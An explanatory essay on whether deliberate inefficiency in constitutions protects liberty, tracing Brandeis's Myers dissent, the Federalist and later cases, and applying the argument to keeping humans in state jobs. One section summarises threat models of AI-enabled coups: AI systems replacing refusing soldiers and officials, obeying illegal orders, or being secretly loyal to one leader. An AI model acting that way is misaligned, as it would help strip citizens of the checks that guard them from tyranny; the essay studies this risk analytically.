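# Deliberate inefficiency in constitutions as a justification for costly human requirements

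## What is the argument, and why is it now made about AI?

Many constitutions divide power among several institutions, which makes government slower and costlier than it would be under a single commander. Defenders of these constitutions have long argued that the slowness is worth having because it protects people from tyranny. Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) now use a similar argument to explain why a state might keep people in jobs that machines could do for less. The best-known American statement of the older argument is a short passage in a dissent in *Myers v. United States* (1926), a Supreme Court case about a postmaster's back pay.

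Frank Myers began a four-year term as postmaster of Portland, Oregon, in July 1917. In January 1920 his superiors demanded his resignation. He refused, and on 2 February the Postmaster General dismissed him on President Woodrow Wilson's orders. An 1876 statute required the Senate's consent to appoint or remove a postmaster of Myers's rank, and Wilson had not sought it for the removal. Myers protested and took no other work until his term ran out, and he sued for $8,838.71 in salary. He died before the case was over, and the administrator of his estate continued it.

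Chief Justice William Howard Taft, writing for the majority, ruled against her and held that Congress could not make the President's power of removal depend on the Senate. The Constitution gives the executive power to one President and charges him with the faithful execution of the laws. He must act through subordinates because he cannot execute the laws alone, and Taft concluded that he must be free to remove those he can no longer be responsible for. Taft thought a Senate veto over dismissals would burden the President much more than its veto over appointments. A President can usually find another nominee if the Senate rejects one, but if he cannot dismiss an officer, he is stuck with someone whose failings he knows better than any senator does. Taft also recalled that the framers created a strong executive to escape what he called the "humiliating weakness" of Congress during the Revolution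 and under the Articles of Confederation, the looser union that preceded the Constitution.

Justice Louis Brandeis, in dissent, took a different view of the Constitution's purpose. He wrote that the Convention of 1787 adopted the separation of powers "not to promote efficiency but to preclude the exercise of arbitrary power". Dividing government among three departments would inevitably cause friction, and he thought this friction was how the people would be saved from autocracy. He added that the President already depended on Congress, which can decline to create an office he needs, refuse to fund it, or set conditions that keep the right people out. If the laws then go unexecuted, Brandeis argued, Congress is at fault, and a President who did his best with what he had has done his duty. He saw the Senate's say over a postmaster's dismissal as another such dependence.

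His view of the removal power has never become law, and it is further from becoming law now than it was in 1926. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court voted six to three to extend Taft's rule to the members of the Federal Trade Commission, a regulatory agency, and overruled what remained of a 1935 precedent that had protected them from dismissal at will. The part of his dissent that survived is its explanation of why anyone would divide power, which later courts used in other disputes.

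### Separation, and checks

Brandeis wrote of the "separation of powers", a phrase that people use for two arrangements that partly conflict. In the strict sense, one body makes the laws, another carries them out, a third judges disputes under them, and none does the work of the others. The second arrangement, checks and balances, gives each body a limited share in the others' work so that it can stop them. For example, a President can veto a bill, a legislature can impeach a judge or a minister, and the American Senate can reject a nominee.

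Some Anti-Federalists, who opposed the proposed Constitution, objected to this mixing of powers from the start, according to the Heritage Foundation. They protested that the Senate should have no part in treaties or appointments. James Madison replied that a working separation needs some checks across the branches, which help to keep any one of them from dominating. Some critics still argue, as the legal scholar Aileen Kavanagh describes, that checks undermine separation because they involve the branches in supervising one another, when the ideal seems to require as much independence as possible. M. J. C. Vile, in *Doctrine of the Separation of Powers*, judged that the doctrine had uniformly failed to support an effective and stable political system on its own, and that constitutional theorists had therefore combined it with other ideas, including checks and balances. Waldron, in *Separation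 of Powers in Thought and Practice*, objects that writers often fail to distinguish the reasons for separation from those for checks and for dispersing power in general.

Waldron's complaint fits *Myers* rather well. Taft argued from separation in the strict sense. He would keep the branches apart wherever the text did not expressly blend them, so on his reading the Senate had no part in a dismissal. Brandeis also used the phrase "separation of powers", but his argument depends on the Senate's power to refuse, which is a check. Strict separation can even make government faster, since it leaves each branch free to act alone in its own field. So the claim that inefficiency protects liberty is mostly a claim about checks and about spreading power among many people. Brandeis called the mechanism "friction", which can be defined exactly as the delay, expense or risk of refusal that a rule adds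 to the use of state power.

### The steps of the argument

Brandeis supported his reading with history (colonial charters, early state practice, proposals that the Convention turned down) and left the mechanism largely unstated. Spelled out, it runs roughly like this:

1. Abuse of power needs the cooperation of others. A president who wants to imprison his critics needs police to arrest them, prosecutors to bring charges, a court to convict, guards, and a legislature that keeps paying for all of it.
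2. Each of these people can refuse. Short of refusing, they can delay, by asking for the order in writing or for a lawyer's opinion on it.
3. Delay gives opponents time. They can find out what is going on, tell the public, go to court, or organise a strike or an election campaign.
4. A rule cannot pick out the abuses in advance, so it slows honest business as well. Supporters of the rule accept that cost to ordinary government as the price of the protection.

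*Myers* bears most directly on the second step. An official whom the President can dismiss overnight may still refuse an order, but probably only once, and his replacement will have noticed what happened. Officials can realistically refuse only if something protects them, as the Senate's consent to dismissals did. The majority in *Slaughter* saw the same dependence as a source of accountability. Subordinates whom the President can remove are accountable to him, and he is accountable to the voters. Officials he cannot remove break that chain, and the justices doubted that such officials end up independent at all, since they often become more subservient to Congress. On this view, friction weakens a clear line of responsibility, which is itself a safeguard against abuse.

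The third step assumes that opponents exist and are free enough to use the time. In a country with no independent press or working courts, a month's delay may change nothing.

The harm in the fourth step also goes beyond delay, because a requirement of consent can block the correction of an abuse as readily as the abuse itself. Nothing in the case suggests that the Portland postmaster was a thief, but if he had been, the rule that Brandeis defended would have let a friendly Senate keep him in his post. Anyone who makes the argument therefore has to believe that the abuses friction prevents are worse, or harder to undo, than the ones it leaves uncorrected. That belief is plausible when the abuse is the end of free government, but much less obvious for everyday misconduct.

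### Requirements that people do the work

In Brandeis's case, the body that could refuse was another branch of government. The newer argument instead concerns human requirements, which are rules requiring people to carry out or approve some function of the state, even where a machine could do it more cheaply.

The jury is a familiar example. The prosecution cannot obtain a conviction in a jury trial unless a panel of ordinary citizens agrees, even though a judge sitting alone would be quicker. Jury service takes people away from their work for days or longer, and most jurors have no training in weighing evidence. Another example is the two-person rule, best known from the handling of nuclear weapons. It requires two authorised people to act before certain steps can go ahead, although using one officer would cost half as much.

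The two-person rule mainly guards against one careless, unstable or disloyal individual, while the jury guards against, among other things, the state that brings the charge. But both make a grave act depend on the agreement of someone who may withhold it. Both could also be automated with little visible change to the procedure. If a program weighed the evidence or turned the second key, there would still be a verdict or two keys, but fewer people would be able to refuse.

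A juror or a launch officer is in a weaker position than the Senate. The Senate has its own electorate and constitutional powers, whereas the person who satisfies a human requirement often works inside the institution that gives the order. It is therefore an open question whether an argument made for rival branches still holds for individual employees.

### What AI changes

States employed soldiers, clerks and tax collectors because nothing else could do the work. Any protection of liberty that came from the chance that these people might refuse was a by-product, and it cost nothing beyond wages the state had to pay anyway. If machines can do the work, the protection lasts only as long as somebody decides to keep paying people to do it.

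Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, raises this worry in *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026). The document describes the values and conduct the company wants from its models and is used in training; it is not a legal constitution. It discusses power grabs, which are attempts to take or keep political power by illegitimate means, from inside or outside government. In the past, Anthropic writes, people who attempted one needed soldiers to follow orders, officials to implement policies and citizens to comply. That need "acts as a natural check", because a clearly illegitimate scheme becomes difficult or impossible when enough people refuse to take part. Advanced AI could remove the check by doing the work of the people whose cooperation was needed.

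*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by the research organisation Forethought, had made the same case at greater length the year before. It starts from the observation that even dictators rely on others. Armies need personnel, governments need civil servants, and an economy needs a workforce, so some power stays spread through society whoever is formally in charge. AI could make it feasible to replace all these people with systems loyal to one person or a small group. Strikes and civil disobedience would then lose much of their force, because the new rulers could replace the strikers. They could later replace even their own allies, the last people whose wishes they had to consider.

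One of the report's scenarios shows how this might happen without anyone planning a coup. During a confrontation with a rival power, officials buy AI-controlled robots to replace soldiers. The head of state insists that the robots obey him as commander-in-chief. Everyone is in a hurry, and the developers train the system to follow both the law and the head of state without making clear which comes first when they conflict. In some circumstances, the system will then carry out an illegal order that a human soldier might have refused.

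Tom Davidson, who co-wrote the report, explained the underlying politics on the AI risk podcast AXRP, in the episode *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*. He mentioned a military government in Ghana that took power in a coup and eventually handed it back to a more democratic regime. Discontent had spread through parts of society that the country needed to function, and the soldiers could not force everyone to cooperate. Davidson argued that elected leaders who dismantle the checks on their own power face a similar limit. They depend on many supporters and officials, so they need justifications those people can accept, which rules out the most brazen moves. A leader with capable and obedient AI systems would need fewer justifications.

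Davidson also pointed out that the cooperation a coup needs is often no more than acquiescence, which complicates the first step of the argument. A plotter with a tenth of the army can win if he seizes the right buildings and convinces the other nine tenths that everyone else has already joined him. Likewise, if a tenth of a country's military AI systems were secretly loyal to one person, and the rest did nothing in a constitutional crisis, that could be enough. A state might therefore lose the check long before it had automated everything. It also seems to follow that keeping people employed is not enough, because they have to hold posts in which their refusal would stop something.

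All this is a conditional forecast. Forethought's report concerns AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons development and strategic planning, far beyond the systems of April 2025, and the danger from openly loyal systems arises only once governments and armies deploy them. Forethought does not assume that such systems would be blindly obedient by default. It expects considerable pressure to make them follow the law, but doubts that the pressure would hold in a crisis or against a determined leader. Anthropic's remedy is to ask Claude, in its constitution, to refuse to help as one of the "many hands" that a power grab requires. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, a critique in the *California Law Review*, points out that this constitution does not govern the version of Claude that the company supplies to the US military. A human requirement is a more old-fashioned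 remedy, a rule that the state must keep paying people to do jobs that once could not be done without them.

The main objection is that a state that keeps deliberate inefficiencies may lose to a rival that does not, either in war or through slower growth, and could then lose the liberty those inefficiencies were protecting. Forethought makes part of this objection itself, since it expects military rivalry to push armies into automating even where commanders would prefer to wait.

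## Did the authors of the US Constitution want an inefficient government?

Brandeis claimed that efficiency was not the aim of the Convention of 1787. The historical record supports roughly half of that claim. The delegates deliberately made it hard to pass a law or start a war, and the Constitution's defenders admitted that some good laws would fail as a result. But the delegates also created a single President because government by committee had gone badly, and they wanted him to act quickly.

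Much of the evidence comes from *The Federalist*, 85 essays that Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay wrote in 1787 and 1788 to persuade New York to ratify the Constitution. Hamilton and Madison had been delegates to the Constitutional Convention and knew its arguments at first hand. But they were campaigning for the finished text, and the reasons they gave publicly may differ from the reasons delegates had for voting for a particular clause.

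### Slowing the law down

In Federalist 47, Madison called the accumulation of legislative, executive and judicial power in the same hands "the very definition of tyranny". He thought this was true whether one person or many held the power, and even if the people had elected them. His reasoning came from the French jurist Montesquieu. A body that both writes and enforces the law can write an oppressive law in order to enforce it oppressively, and nobody outside that body can refuse.

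Madison doubted that a written boundary between the branches would hold by itself. In Federalist 48 he dismissed such boundaries as "parchment barriers", and he thought the legislature was the branch most likely to cross them. Saikrishna Prakash, a law professor writing in the Heritage Foundation's *A Note on the Separation of Powers*, gives the example of Pennsylvania, where the executive council had no veto and the single-chamber assembly repeatedly took over the work of the other two branches.

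Madison's remedy in Federalist 51 is to give each branch the means to resist the others, and the people in it a personal motive to use them: "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition." A senator who defends the Senate's powers also defends his own importance, so the arrangement can work even if he is not especially virtuous. Political parties complicate this. Prakash reports that some scholars think the system works only when different parties control the branches, because politicians rarely check their own allies.

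The second chamber and the veto make laws harder to pass. Federalist 62, which scholars usually credit to Madison, defends the Senate partly as a safeguard against betrayal, since two separate bodies would have to join in any scheme to usurp power. But much of the essay is about ordinary bad lawmaking. It argues that large single assemblies give way to sudden passions and change the law so often that nobody who knows it today can guess what it will be tomorrow. Prudent merchants therefore will not risk money on a new trade that may become illegal before their plans are complete. The essay concedes that requiring a second chamber's consent will sometimes do harm, but accepts this on the grounds that American governments suffered mostly from making too many laws too easily.

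Hamilton openly accepted the same tradeoff in Federalist 73, when he defended the President's veto. The veto was mainly meant to let the President defend his office against Congress, but it was also meant to make bad laws less likely to pass "through haste, inadvertence, or design". Hamilton knew that the veto could stop good laws too, but he thought preventing a number of bad laws was worth losing a few good ones. Congress could still override the President with a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

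The veto does more good than harm if existing law is tolerable and most of the bills it stops deserve to be stopped. A country that urgently needs new laws would be worse off with it. Preventing tyranny is only part of its purpose. It also guards against mistakes made through haste or inadvertence, and a slower procedure that catches mistakes makes for better government. Hamilton and Madison probably would not have agreed that every delay they added made government less efficient.

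### What the delegates were getting away from

Even before the Constitution, the United States had a government that found it hard to act. Under the Articles of Confederation, each state had one vote in a single-chamber Congress. Important matters such as war, treaties and borrowing needed the votes of nine of the thirteen states, and an amendment needed all thirteen. Congress could not tax and had to ask the states for money. When it proposed a duty on imports to pay its debts, Rhode Island's refusal in 1782 was enough to stop the plan. In his concurrence in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), a Supreme Court case about tariffs, Justice Neil Gorsuch recalls that the national government was laden with debt and had few ways to repay it.

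The men who met in Philadelphia thought the Articles of Confederation were failing, even though the Articles should have been very safe if friction reliably protected liberty. In Federalist 22, Hamilton complained that when a few states were absent, a single vote could stop Congress from acting. He argued that the real effect of such a minority veto was to destroy the government's energy.

The Articles also set up no separate executive, so members of Congress ran the Revolutionary War through committees in between their other duties. George Washington, who commanded the army, complained that this arrangement had a "vital and inherent Principle of Delay", in a letter that the U.S. Supreme Court quoted in *Slaughter*. He also thought it made neglect of duty impossible to punish. Congress tried boards that included outsiders, then in 1781 replaced them with single officers in charge of finance,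 war and foreign affairs. The merchant Robert Morris ran finance. After he left in 1784, Congress went back to a treasury board.

In "The Efficiency Side of Separated Powers" (1971), the political scientist Louis Fisher used this history to argue against Brandeis. He held that Americans adopted a separate executive in large part because of their administrative experience. Congress had learned that a large assembly cannot manage details and had begun to hand them to individual officers years before the Convention met. On this account, the delegates separated the executive from the legislature at least partly to get the work done. Fisher has strong evidence about why there is a President, but it has much less to do with the Senate or the veto, which did not meet an administrative need.

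N. W. Barber, a constitutional theorist, went further in "Prelude to the Separation of Powers" (2001), arguing that the core of the doctrine is efficiency rather than liberty, and that separating powers means matching each task to the institution best suited to it. This is a theory of what separation is for, so it cannot settle what the delegates of 1787 had in mind, but it does show that the answer depends heavily on what "efficiency" means. Brandeis used the word to mean something close to speed and ease of action. In Barber's sense, a slow legislature can be efficient if slowness helps it do its particular job well, and by that standard Federalist 62 is an argument for efficiency too.

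### The case for energy

Fear of another king had led most states to create governors who could act only with a council's consent, and several delegates wanted a council at the head of the national government as well. Edmund Randolph of Virginia called a single executive the "foetus of monarchy". James Wilson of Pennsylvania replied that a single executive was the best safeguard against monarchy. He argued that one person would have the vigour to stand up to the legislature, and that the public could hold him responsible.

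Hamilton expanded on this in Federalist 70, where he argued that good government requires "energy in the executive", meaning the capacity to act with decision, secrecy and speed. He thought a country needed it to defend against foreign attack, to administer the laws steadily, and to protect liberty against faction and disorder. His first requirement was that one person hold the executive power, because several people sharing it would disagree and delay urgent business.

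Hamilton's other objection was that a group is hard to blame. He wrote that putting several people in charge tends "to conceal faults and destroy responsibility", because each can accuse the others. The public then loses two protections: the pressure of its own opinion and an easy way to find out who has misbehaved. Brandeis took the opposite view, that sharing power protects the public.

It is risky to read a general theory into all this, because the delegates' trust in a single executive was partly trust in Washington. Everybody at the Convention knew that he would be the first President. According to the South Carolina delegate Pierce Butler, members shaped the powers of the office by their opinion of his character.

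### Slow to decide, quick to carry out

Hamilton saw no contradiction between defending the veto and demanding an energetic executive, because making laws and carrying them out are different kinds of work. In a legislature, he said in Federalist 70, "promptitude of decision is oftener an evil than a benefit". Quarrels between parties may block a useful plan, but they also encourage deliberation and restrain the majority. Once a law has passed, opposition among the people who carry it out no longer has that benefit and only weakens the execution. The Constitution's text follows this division fairly closely.

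| Power | Whose agreement it needs |
|---|---|
| Making a law | House, Senate and President, or two thirds of each chamber over his veto |
| Taxing | The same, and the bill must begin in the House |
| Spending | An appropriation made by law |
| Declaring war | Congress |
| Making a treaty | President and two thirds of the senators present |
| Appointing senior officers | President and Senate |
| Convicting someone of a federal crime at trial | A jury |
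| Commanding the armed forces | President alone |
| Pardoning federal offences | President alone |
| Directing the execution of the laws | President, through his officers |

The debate on war on 17 August 1787 shows most clearly that the delegates thought about speed. The draft gave Congress the power to "make war". Charles Pinckney of South Carolina objected that the legislature was too slow and would meet only once a year. Butler was ready to give the power to the President. Madison and Elbridge Gerry of Massachusetts proposed instead to change "make" to "declare", which would leave the President free to repel a sudden attack. George Mason of Virginia supported the change and said he was for "clogging rather than facilitating war". The delegates adopted it, so starting a war would still require a slow decision by Congress, but the President could respond quickly to an invasion.

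Brandeis was therefore right about a good part of the Constitution. Mason wanted an obstacle to war because going to war was too easy. But the slogan fails as a description of the whole design, and its plausibility depends on what the new government is compared with. That government was slower than one commander would have been, and slower than Pennsylvania's single assembly, but much faster than the government it replaced. It could tax without asking the states, pass ordinary laws by simple majorities and amend its constitution without unanimous consent. The delegates removed many obstacles to government action and kept or added some in selected places.

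This makes it harder to cite them in favour of human requirements. Soldiers, police officers and clerks mostly carry out other people's decisions, and execution is the part of government Hamilton wanted to be quick. He would not have recommended a reluctant army as a safeguard. A defender of human requirements can fairly answer that nobody in 1787 had to choose between an energetic executive and a human one, since even an energetic President had to act by instructing people. Juries are an easier case because the Constitution itself requires them.

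The dispute behind *Myers* is a borderline case, because dismissing a postmaster is part of running the executive but the Senate shares in appointing him. Apart from impeachment, the Constitution does not mention dismissal, and Taft acknowledged in his opinion that the Convention did not discuss it. Hamilton and Madison each took the position one would expect of the other. Hamilton, who favored an energetic executive, wrote in Federalist 77 that the Senate's consent would be necessary "to displace as well as to appoint". He presented this as an advantage, because a new President could not turn out the whole government at once. Madison told the First Congress in 1789, despite his advocacy of checks, that the President alone must hold the power of removal, so that officials answered to him and he to the public.

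In *Slaughter*, the majority of the U.S. Supreme Court answered that Hamilton may have meant "replace" when he wrote "displace", and that by 1793 he agreed with Madison anyway. In her dissent, Justice Sonia Sotomayor treats Hamilton's first view as evidence that people at the time saw no conflict between having a single executive and limiting removal. She adds that Parliament had often restricted the Crown's power to dismiss even senior officers. I'd put little weight on either reading alone, since the Constitutional Convention left the question open.

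### How judges have used the argument

A year before *Myers*, Taft had described how Congress can obstruct the government. The Congressional Research Service's *Separating Power* (2014), a short legal note for Congress, quotes his opinion in *Ex parte Grossman* (1925). Taft wrote that one chamber can stop the government's operations by withholding all appropriations, and that the Senate can hold up every appointment that needs its consent. He concluded that each branch depends on the other two if government is to go on at all.

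Later judges used the idea mainly to reject shortcuts. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), the Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills to avert a strike during the Korean War. Justice Felix Frankfurter conceded that the American system of government sometimes needs "swiftly moving authority" that it lacks, but said its designers had thought the safeguards justified this. In *NLRB v. Noel Canning* (2014), the government argued for a broad reading of the President's power to fill posts while the Senate is in recess, warning that the executive could not function if the Senate could block the use of that power. The Court replied that the power was not meant to overcome serious friction between institutions.

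*INS v. Chadha* (1983) contains the best-known statement after Brandeis's. Jagdish Chadha had overstayed his student visa, and an immigration judge suspended his deportation on the grounds of extreme hardship. A statute let either chamber of Congress cancel such a decision, and the House cancelled this one without debate or a recorded vote. The Supreme Court struck the procedure down because cancelling the suspension changed Chadha's legal rights and so amounted to making law, which requires both chambers and a chance for the President to veto. Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that the framers "ranked other values higher than efficiency". His statement is more careful than Brandeis's, since the framers could have ranked other values higher and still wanted efficiency.

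The slower procedure that the Court restored protected Chadha from a hurried decision by a single chamber. But the legislative veto was itself a check, which Congress had written into nearly 300 provisions over fifty years, mostly to keep some control over powers it had delegated to the executive. Justice Byron White pointed out in dissent that, without it, Congress had to choose between writing impossibly detailed laws and giving up control. By making lawmaking slower, the ruling also gave the executive more freedom, because Congress now needs a new law to reverse an executive decision, and the President can veto that law.

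*Learning Resources*, which the Supreme Court decided on 20 February 2026, concerned tariffs that President Trump had imposed and raised quickly. He had declared national emergencies over drug smuggling and trade deficits and imposed the tariffs under a 1977 statute that allows a President to "regulate" imports in an emergency. Within about a week he raised one of the tariffs on Chinese goods from 34 to 84 and then to 125 per cent. The Court held, six to three, that the statute did not authorise any tariffs.

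Gorsuch ended his concurrence with a defence of slow lawmaking. Legislating can be hard and take time, he wrote, but its deliberative nature "was the whole point of its design". It draws on the judgment of many representatives and forces them to compromise, and laws that need broad support tend to last, so people can plan their lives around them. Lawfare observes that Gorsuch values sending major decisions through Congress as a constitutional good in itself. His point about planning resembles Federalist 62, which describes a merchant who cannot plan. But one example from his own history does not fit the claim that such laws last. Congress debated the first tariff act item by item, down to ten cents on a bushel of malt, and meant it to last seven years, but replaced it after barely one.

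No other justice joined Gorsuch's opinion. The Court's holding rests on the words of the statute, and three of the six justices in the majority thought ordinary interpretation was enough. *Chadha* likewise rested on explicit clauses about how a bill becomes law. In both cases, the friction argument explains why inconvenience is no excuse for avoiding a procedure, but a judge can't use it to determine which procedures the Constitution requires, which was the question in *Slaughter*.

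Brandeis's side had come closest to winning in the Supreme Court's *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), which *Slaughter* overruled. William Donovan, arguing for the estate of a dismissed Federal Trade Commissioner, distinguished the protection in that case from the Senate's veto in *Myers*. A rule requiring cause leaves the decision with the President and obliges him only to have a proper reason, so it adds less friction than a veto.

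The majority in *Slaughter* rejected even this milder rule, relying heavily on Federalist 70 and the record of failed committees. Critics dispute the history. The Regulatory Review's *Article II Removal Power and the Roberts Court's Reckless Hubris* (2026) accuses Chief Justice John Roberts of picking the evidence that suited him and playing down conflict among the founders. *A President Unbound*, a commentary in the *California Law Review*, traces the underlying theory of presidential power to young lawyers in the Reagan administration, including Roberts. The Court left some limits on removal in place. *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (Bomboy, 2026) reports that the Court ruled on the same day that the administration had wrongly denied a Federal Reserve official the chance to argue her case when Trump dismissed her for cause.

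Gorsuch joined the majority in *Slaughter* too, and the two positions are consistent if one accepts Hamilton's division between slow lawmaking and quick execution. But, as Gorsuch explains in his concurrence there, the agencies both make law and execute it. Congress has empowered them to write binding rules and judge disputes, perhaps because it expected their heads to be independent, and a President who controls those heads now controls these powers too. Gorsuch cites Federalist 47 on the danger of combining powers in this way. He also notes that the administration has moved to remove the usual protection from dismissal for tens of thousands more civil service posts.

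Congress could take the powers back, but a President who wants to keep them will veto the attempt. Gorsuch calls this a ratchet, because Congress gave the powers away by simple majority but may need two thirds of both chambers to recover them. Hamilton defended the veto as a way to stop bad laws and protect a weak President. Here it would protect a strong President by stopping a law meant to divide power again.

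## How does needing more people's consent stop an abuse, and what does it cost?

Hamilton thought it was worth losing a few good laws to stop some bad ones, but he had no method for deciding how many good laws were too many to lose. The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock offered one in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). They imagined a citizen choosing a constitution he would have to live under, and worked out how many people's consent he would want the government to need before it could act.

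### Two costs that pull in opposite directions

This citizen faces two costs. External cost is the harm he suffers from decisions that did not require his agreement, such as a tax that pays for a service in another district. Decision cost is the time, effort and opportunities lost in getting the required agreement.

*A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, the chapter that sets out the model, describes a group of N members in which k must agree to a decision. The external cost C(k) is the harm a member expects from decisions that go against him. It falls as k rises and reaches zero at k = N, when nothing can happen without his consent. The decision cost D(k), the burden of bargaining, rises with k. He should choose the k at which C(k) + D(k) is smallest. Below that k, requiring one more person's agreement lowers the external cost by more than it raises the decision cost, and above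 it the reverse is true.

Buchanan and Tullock use road repairs to illustrate what happens when one person's consent is enough. In their example, any resident can order the city to mend his street, and a property tax pays for the work. Each resident gets the whole benefit of his own smooth road but pays only a small part of the bill, so residents order too many repairs and everyone's taxes go up. Requiring even one other resident to agree would stop some of these orders.

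Bargaining is fairly easy when a decision needs only a few members' agreement, because if one asks too much, the others can turn to someone else. When everyone must agree, no one can be replaced, so each member can hold out for the entire gain and the most stubborn do best. Buchanan and Tullock thought that decision costs in a large group might approach infinity if they include the worthwhile bargains never struck. The best-known real example is Poland–Lithuania's liberum veto, which let a single deputy stop the whole parliament.

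The decision cost drops quickly once the rule requires less than unanimity. *The Costs of Decision-Making*, a later chapter of the book, gives the example of towns where a fifth of the nearby owners can block a change in how someone may use his land. The applicant needs the consent of the other four fifths, but no single neighbour can demand a fortune from him. Dictatorship would have the lowest decision cost of all, and Buchanan and Tullock grant that this is the "element of truth" in the idea that dictatorships are efficient.

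A country should therefore not use the same rule for every decision. Where a decision could ruin someone, such as confiscating his property, the external cost stays high until almost everyone must agree. A sensible citizen will then put up with very slow decisions, or prefer that the state stay out of the matter. For mosquito control he will accept a looser rule. Simple majority has no special standing here, and Buchanan and Tullock saw little difference between requiring 51 per cent and requiring 49. They also noticed that, up to a point, a stricter rule makes a larger government acceptable, because people will hand more tasks to the state if they know it can't easily turn those tasks against them. This runs against the usual picture of checks as a way to keep government small.

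The curves have no numbers, and they depend on the citizen not knowing whether he will usually be on the winning side. Buchanan and Tullock accepted that their analysis has little relevance to a society split into fixed groups, one of which already dominates, because that group has no selfish reason to give the others a veto. The model also leaves out rival states, so it doesn't count the harm of acting more slowly than an enemy.

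This reasoning is also difficult to apply to soldiers and clerks. External cost reaches zero under unanimity because the potential victim has to consent. But an official who can refuse an order is usually not the person it would harm, so requiring his consent protects the victim only if he cares about her or about the law.

### Veto players

Buchanan and Tullock count how many people must agree, but what those people want also matters. The political scientist George Tsebelis (1995), in *Decision Making in Political Systems*, uses the term veto player for any person or body that must agree before policy can change. The parliament is the veto player in Greece, while the United States normally has the House, the Senate and the President. Policy is harder to change when there are more veto players, when their aims differ more, and when each is more united internally. Unity matters because a divided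 chamber can often find a different majority for a different compromise.

Suppose two parties must agree on a tax rate that now stands at 30 per cent, and each prefers whichever rate is closer to its ideal. One party wants 40, so it will accept anything between 30 and 50. The other wants 50, so it will accept anything between 30 and 70. They can agree on any rate between 30 and 50. Giving a veto to a third party that wants 45 makes no difference, because it will accept anything between 30 and 60. But if a party that wants 25 gets a veto, no change is possible, because it will accept only a cut and the other two will accept only an increase.

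In *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* (2000), Tsebelis says that a veto player like the third party is "absorbed" by the others. His example is France under President François Mitterrand, who refused to sign the government's ordinances when a right-wing majority controlled parliament. The majority had to pass the same measures as ordinary laws. A President from the majority's own camp would have had the same power to refuse but no reason to use it. So while one disciplined party holds every office, a constitution with several checks on paper can have only one in practice.

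Requiring every government's consent seems to have slowed lawmaking in the European Union. Until the Single European Act of 1987, its Council of Ministers normally acted only if every government agreed. After the Act let a large majority decide, hundreds of laws followed, and Tsebelis reports that the single market was complete within five years. The new rule probably wasn't the only cause, since the governments that signed the Act presumably already wanted a single market.

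Written rules can also understate how much agreement a decision needs. On paper, the American Senate passes laws by simple majority, but a minority can prolong debate on most bills unless three fifths of the senators vote to end it, so important bills usually need some support from both parties. In the European Parliament, certain amendments need the votes of more than half of all members, including those absent. If a third are absent, more than three quarters of those present have to agree.

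Tsebelis declines to call any of this good or bad, since whether someone wants a policy to be hard to change depends on whether they like it. *Veto Players and Policy Trade-Offs* reports that many writers treat keeping good policies and changing outdated ones as conflicting aims. Veto players therefore protect whatever is already in place, including an abuse. But Tsebelis warns that in a deadlocked system, judges and bureaucrats may start making policy themselves, or the government or even the regime may fall.

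Veto-player theory is mostly about lawful changes of policy. Someone attempting a power grab will not ask the Senate to approve it, but he still needs people to carry it out.

### Fifty officials

An example with invented probabilities illustrates how much protection those people could provide. Suppose an abusive order takes effect only if all n officials comply, and each independently refuses with probability 10 per cent. The order then goes through with probability 0.9ⁿ. Suppose also that each official mistakenly blocks 1 per cent of lawful orders.

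| Officials, and refusals allowed | Abuse passes if each refuses 10% of the time | Abuse passes if each refuses 30% of the time | Lawful orders that fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, none | 90% | 70% | 1% |
| 10, none | 35% | 3% | 10% |
| 50, none | 0.5% | under 0.001% | 40% |
| 50, up to two | 11% | under 0.001% | 1.4% |
| 50, up to five | 62% | 0.07% | about 0.001% |

If an order needs all fifty officials to comply, an abusive one will almost always fail, even when each official, deciding independently, would obey it nine times out of ten. But the same requirement also stops about 40 per cent of lawful orders if each official mistakenly fails to carry out one in a hundred, so a tax office run this way would barely function.

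If an order can go ahead despite up to five refusals out of fifty, nearly all lawful business goes ahead too. Protection against abuse then depends heavily on how willing the officials are to refuse. At a refusal rate of 10 per cent, five officials refuse on average, so the abuse succeeds 62 per cent of the time. At 20 per cent it succeeds about 5 per cent of the time, and at 30 per cent less than one time in a thousand. Allowing only two refusals would be a better compromise if the true rate were 10 per cent, but whoever writes the rule is unlikely to know it.

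How many people can refuse an order before it fails often depends on how easily the leader can do without them, rather than on rules. Tom Davidson gives the example of a coup that succeeds with a tenth of the army while the rest stand aside. In that case, 45 of the fifty could refuse to help and the plot would still work.

A leader may also try again. If ten officials must all comply, an abuse has a 35 per cent chance of succeeding at the first attempt, but a 72 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts, assuming the attempts are independent. A refusal gives lasting protection only if it makes the next attempt harder, for example by alerting the press or starting an investigation.

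### When officials watch one another

All these figures unrealistically assume that each official decides alone. Claus (2025), in *The Law of Constitutional Capture*, argues that officials accept certain rules as law and certain people as leaders largely because they expect other officials to do the same. The expectation sustains itself because an official who disobeys risks punishment from colleagues, who may get into trouble themselves if they let him off. A clerk may suspect that half his department hates an order and still not dare to refuse it, because he cannot tell what the others will do.

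Requiring many officials' consent offers much less protection when their decisions are linked. Suppose that half the time, all fifty officials believe everyone else will comply, and nobody refuses. The rest of the time, each refuses with probability 20 per cent. The average refusal rate is still 10 per cent. But if all fifty must comply for the abuse to happen, it now succeeds about half the time, roughly a hundred times as often as it would if they decided independently. Hiring another fifty officials would not help, because they would share the same belief about what others will do.

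A leader can also choose who the officials are. In Claus's account, the leader builds personal loyalty through favours and fear, until officials decide what to do by asking what he would want. Claus quotes the legal scholars Rosalind Dixon and David Landau, who say that a government can deal with an obstructive court or watchdog by cutting its powers or by packing it with supporters. Packing is usually worse, they argue, because the government can then use the institution as a weapon.

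Suppose the leader fills forty of the fifty posts with people who never refuse him, and each of the remaining ten refuses an abuse 30 per cent of the time. If the order can be carried out despite five refusals, it now succeeds 95 per cent of the time, compared with less than 0.1 per cent before. If all fifty must comply, the ten still stop the abuse 97 per cent of the time, but only until the leader replaces them too.

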